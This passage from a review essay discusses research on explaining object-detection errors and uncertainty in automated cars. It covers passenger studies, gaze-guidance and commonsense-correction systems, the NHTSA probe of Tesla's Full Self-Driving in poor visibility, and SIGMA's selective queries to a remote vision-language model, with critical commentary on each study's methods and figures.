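Since passengers can do so little, it might be better to hide harmless detection errors from them. *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Oxford with 39 people, who each took three simulated rides in a virtual-reality headset. The rides lasted four to five and a half minutes, and their order varied. A voice explained the car's actions and announced nearby objects.

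On one ride, the voice used vague terms such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any errors. On another, it named objects precisely and was wrong in 1 of 22 explanations, when it called a car a van. On a third, it was wrong in 12 of 24 explanations, and in one of these it said that a green traffic light was switched off. The errors never affected how the car drove, and participants could not take over.

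During each ride, participants could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. Afterward, they rated their feelings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

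Vague explanations did not make people feel safer than specific ones with few errors. Frequent errors in specific explanations clearly made people more anxious. People also had a stronger wish to take over when errors were frequent than when explanations were vague, but the difference between specific explanations with frequent errors and those with few was not statistically significant.

Omeiza and colleagues conclude that passengers prefer specific explanations when the car's detection is nearly perfect. The ratings hardly support this, because passengers rated safety and anxiety almost the same on the ride with vague explanations and the ride with one error. Each ride also took a different route, which may account for some of the differences.

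The results describe how comfortable passengers felt. It may be reasonable for passengers to feel less safe when half of a car's explanations are wrong, and hiding the errors would not improve the detector. But these errors were harmless, so the extra anxiety didn't help passengers avoid harm.

### Three days with an imperfect display

In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) studied how reactions change with repeated use. Fifty people in the United States watched eight-minute videos of drives through the German city of Ulm, one each morning and evening for three days. They imagined they were passengers in a car that needed no human driver.

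Coloured overlays marked vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and traffic signs, and icons above pedestrians showed whether the software expected them to cross. The display gave no number for uncertainty, but it exposed the software's limits by showing its actual output, including flickering labels, false detections and failures to detect people. One participant noticed that it marked a statue as a person.

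Average trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. Perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60, on a scale from −3 to 3. Mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around the car) did not change significantly. The participants rated their own situation awareness, so the study didn't test what they had noticed.

Jansen and colleagues argue that such displays help people form realistic expectations, but their study can't show this because it had no group without the overlays. Participants may simply have become used to watching a car that never crashed. Trust is realistic only if it matches the car's reliability, and the researchers did not compare the two. Trust rose even though some participants were still reporting missed people and bicycles on the last evening.

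Of the 25 people who left comments, 10 described errors that undermined their trust, 9 complained about clutter or flicker, and 1 reported headaches. Several wanted to see the car's planned path, which would show them whether the car was going to respond to an object.

### Answers to passengers' questions

In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) studied text explanations. They showed participants 30-second videos of real drives and told them that the car was autonomous. In the initial study, 17 participants asked more than 300 questions. They believed the car was answering, but a researcher typed the answers. Participants often asked several follow-up questions. Some questions were about the limits of detection, such as whether the light was good enough for the car to see.

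The researchers then tested explanations with 83 other people, who each watched videos of six crashes or near-crashes. After each video, one group received no explanation, a second read a written account of the event, a third could question a language model, and a fourth could do both. Everyone then took a quiz about what had happened.

| Explanation | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
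| Questions and answers | 58.3 |
| Written account | 65.1 |
| Written account, questions and answers | 65.1 |

The written account improved understanding, but being able to ask questions made no significant difference, with or without the account. People may not have known what to ask. The groups' scores for general knowledge of AI didn't clearly differ either, although people who had both forms of explanation did slightly better.

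The quiz favoured the written account because Molaei and colleagues based both on the same expert descriptions of the videos. Those descriptions were also correct, whereas an explanation based on a real detector's output might leave out a pedestrian that the detector missed. People received the explanations after each event, so the study measured how well they understood the event, not whether they would have acted differently.

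### Have people caught more detection errors?

None of these three studies shows that people catch more detection errors with an explanation than without one. The button presses in the Oxford study are the closest evidence. Participants pressed the button about 1.1 times a minute on the ride with 12 errors, compared with 0.4 times a minute on each of the other two rides. But they also pressed it for other reasons, and the researchers did not match the presses to individual errors.

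The voice had also spoken each error aloud, so the participants only had to compare its words with the scene. If the detector missed a pedestrian, someone would have to notice that the announcement or box was missing, which is harder.

Some evidence suggests that uncertainty displays affect what drivers do. Omeiza and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Kunze and colleagues in which a display at the edge of the driver's vision reduced workload and improved takeovers. The improved takeovers don't show that drivers had noticed a wrong or missing box, though they could save lives. But Jansen and colleagues cite a study by Peintner and colleagues in which showing uncertainty as bars and percentages reduced trust and made people slower to respond to the interface.

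Researchers could test the display directly by inserting known detection misses into simulated drives and comparing drivers who have the display with drivers who don't. They would count how often each group braked in time and how often it braked unnecessarily.

### Does more transparency make a driver safer?

The case for showing a supervising driver more of the detector's uncertainty depends on a chain of events:

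1. The car gives a warning while there is still time to respond.
2. The driver notices it.
3. The driver understands what is wrong.
4. The driver responds suitably and in time.

Suppose a monitor warns the driver early enough about 90% of dangerous misses, and each of the three later steps succeeds 80% of the time when the previous one does. The driver then avoids 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 46% of the dangers. If the driver gets so many false alarms that they start ignoring half of the warnings they would otherwise respond to, the figure falls to 23%. At the earlier example's rate of 30 false warnings a minute, a driver would probably ignore most of the warnings.

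Atakishiyev and colleagues cite research by Koo and colleagues in which continuous explanations overloaded and distracted drivers. They suggest alerting drivers when conditions change substantially, when a sensor fails or when the driver needs to take over.

A reassuring display carries a different risk. According to Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, high trust may make drivers less attentive, and drivers who are idle or busy with something else may handle takeovers badly. So the rise in trust over three days would be a mixed result for a driver who has to supervise the car.

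The best argument for transparency is that it can prepare drivers before an emergency. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a study by Ayoub and colleagues in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust when the car clearly showed its limits. A driver who learns that fog has halved the detector's range can put down a phone and watch the road minutes before a pedestrian appears. For this, the driver needs a warning about conditions but doesn't have to interpret individual boxes.

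### Guiding the driver's eyes at takeover

If the car suddenly needs help, the driver has to find the danger. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring, 2025) proposes a system for objects that the car can't identify. The paper is concerned with target fixation, in which a driver stares at one thing and overlooks other dangers or ways to escape.

A camera inside the car would track the driver's gaze. Another part of the system would locate the unidentified object and produce a saliency map of other things relevant to it, such as a car in the next lane. This map would show what the driver should look at, whereas the saliency maps described earlier show what influenced a detector.

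The system would then plan a path for the driver's eyes from where the driver is looking to the hazard, with stops at the other important objects. Arrows or icons projected onto the windscreen would guide the driver's eyes along this path, and colours and sounds would indicate urgency. For the deer, an arrow might lead the driver's eyes past an oncoming car to the kerb, so the driver would know not to swerve into the other lane.

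This design could help the driver notice and understand a warning, but its stops take time. If the driver's eyes rest on two other objects for 0.3 seconds each, the car travels another 8 metres at 50 km/h before the driver looks at the deer. Highly visible alerts can also lengthen reaction times, according to the title of work by Einhäuser and colleagues that the paper cites.

Shleibik and colleagues cite takeover times of 30 to 40 seconds without such help. That presumably covers the whole return to manual driving, since drivers can brake sooner, but it is far longer than EvoEye's median warning time of 4.2 seconds on the simulated highway.

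The proposal is only a concept. Shleibik and colleagues have not built a prototype or tested it with drivers. They also assume that an existing algorithm has already found the hazard, so if no signal rises for the half-hidden pedestrian, the arrows cannot point there.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

When glare or fog affects a whole scene, a car should be able to warn the driver even if it has not identified a particular hazard. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision, can do this. The investigation followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian.

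NHTSA opened the investigation, PE24031, to assess whether the system's engineering controls can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. Opening it was not a finding that the controls failed. A preliminary evaluation is an early stage, after which the agency can close the investigation or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall.

The agency's question covers both whether a system recognises that its cameras are providing poor images and whether it then warns the driver early enough. Better abnormality signals would address the first problem, and earlier warnings or automatic slowing would address the second.

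### Uncertainty that triggers commonsense rules

A car can respond to uncertainty on its own, without waiting for a driver to notice and understand a warning. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, published in January 2026, high uncertainty activates a program that draws conclusions from the behaviour of other cars. For example, if several cars stop at a junction, the light is probably red. If several change lane in the same place, far from any junction, something is probably blocking the road.

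The program looks for groups of at least two nearby vehicles that do the same thing within 20 seconds. When the rules conflict with the detector's output, the program replaces that output with its own conclusion. It also reports the inconsistency it found, which could help an investigator later.

The researchers tested the system in the CARLA simulator. For traffic lights, they added noise to make the detector less reliable and activated the rules when its aleatoric uncertainty was high. These are the results for red lights:

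| Simulated town | Recall, detector | Recall, with rules | Precision, detector | Precision, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 61% | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Town 2 | 58% | 82% | 98% | 98% |
| Town 3 | 42% | 77% | 96% | 98% |
| Town 5 | 79% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

In the experiment with unfamiliar animals, epistemic uncertainty activated the rules. Recall rose from 0 to 29% in one town and to 33% in another, without false alarms, but the system still missed at least two-thirds of the cases. The researchers attribute the misses to imperfect uncertainty estimates, which did not always activate the rules.

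In another experiment, the rules ran all the time and found stopped vehicles with 100% accuracy. But every frame in those recordings contained an obstruction, so a program that always reported one would have scored the same. The lane-change rule also depends on other traffic, and on an empty road at night there would be no other cars swerving around the deer.

### Simulation that decides which uncertainty matters

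High uncertainty about an object behind a fence may make no difference to the car's path. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces SIGMA, a system that tests whether resolving the uncertainty would improve the car's plan. If it would, the car queries a large vision-language model on a remote computer.

SIGMA's onboard detector treats objects with low confidence scores as possibly unknown and predicts how uncertain each object's position is. The software generates several plausible versions of the scene, for example with an obstacle slightly further left or right, and simulates a plan for each. It gives each plan a penalty based on its length, duration, smoothness and risk of collision. The expected planning gain is how much the penalty would fall on average, as a share of the original penalty, if the car knew which version was true.

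Suppose a plan made without knowing whether an object blocks the lane has an expected cost of 12. If the car knew the answer, the best plan would cost 8 in one case and 10 in the other, which averages 9 if both cases are equally likely. The gain from knowing is then (12 − 9) / 12 = 25%. For the object behind the fence, the best plan is the same in every version, so the gain is zero.

SIGMA asks a remote model for help only if the gain outweighs the cost and delay, and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. The model can suggest staying in the lane or moving left or right. The onboard planner checks the suggested path and keeps control of the car.

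In CARLA, Chen and colleagues compared SIGMA with a car that used only its onboard software and with one that requested help at fixed intervals. On a route with four unknown objects, SIGMA made two requests, compared with four at fixed intervals. Further tests used 30 runs for each number of unknown objects. The table gives the average finish time in seconds, counting only successful runs:

| Unknown objects | Onboard only | Fixed intervals | SIGMA |
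|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 42.3 | 43.0 |
| 1 | 48.1 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 47.6 | 45.4 |

SIGMA was the fastest method only when there were two unknown objects. It completed nearly all its runs, and the paper reports a success rate more than 6% above the next-best method, a difference of about two runs out of 30. In a separate test with a moving vehicle of an unfamiliar type, SIGMA finished in 17.3 seconds, compared with 23.4 for the fixed-interval method, because it overtook the vehicle instead of following it. The help therefore changed the car's decision, but the faster trip was not necessarily safer.

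On KITTI, the average box error rose with position uncertainty, from 0.13 for the least uncertain boxes to 0.49 for the most uncertain. Error here is 1 minus the IoU seen from above. The correlation for individual boxes was moderate (0.41), so the signal is better for identifying difficult groups of objects than for predicting the error of a single box.

SIGMA can only simulate alternatives for objects that its onboard detector has detected in some way. In the test images, the detector found 61% of the objects from unknown classes, and the rest could not trigger a request. The researchers had removed partly hidden objects from those images, so the figure does not cover cases like the pedestrian behind the van.
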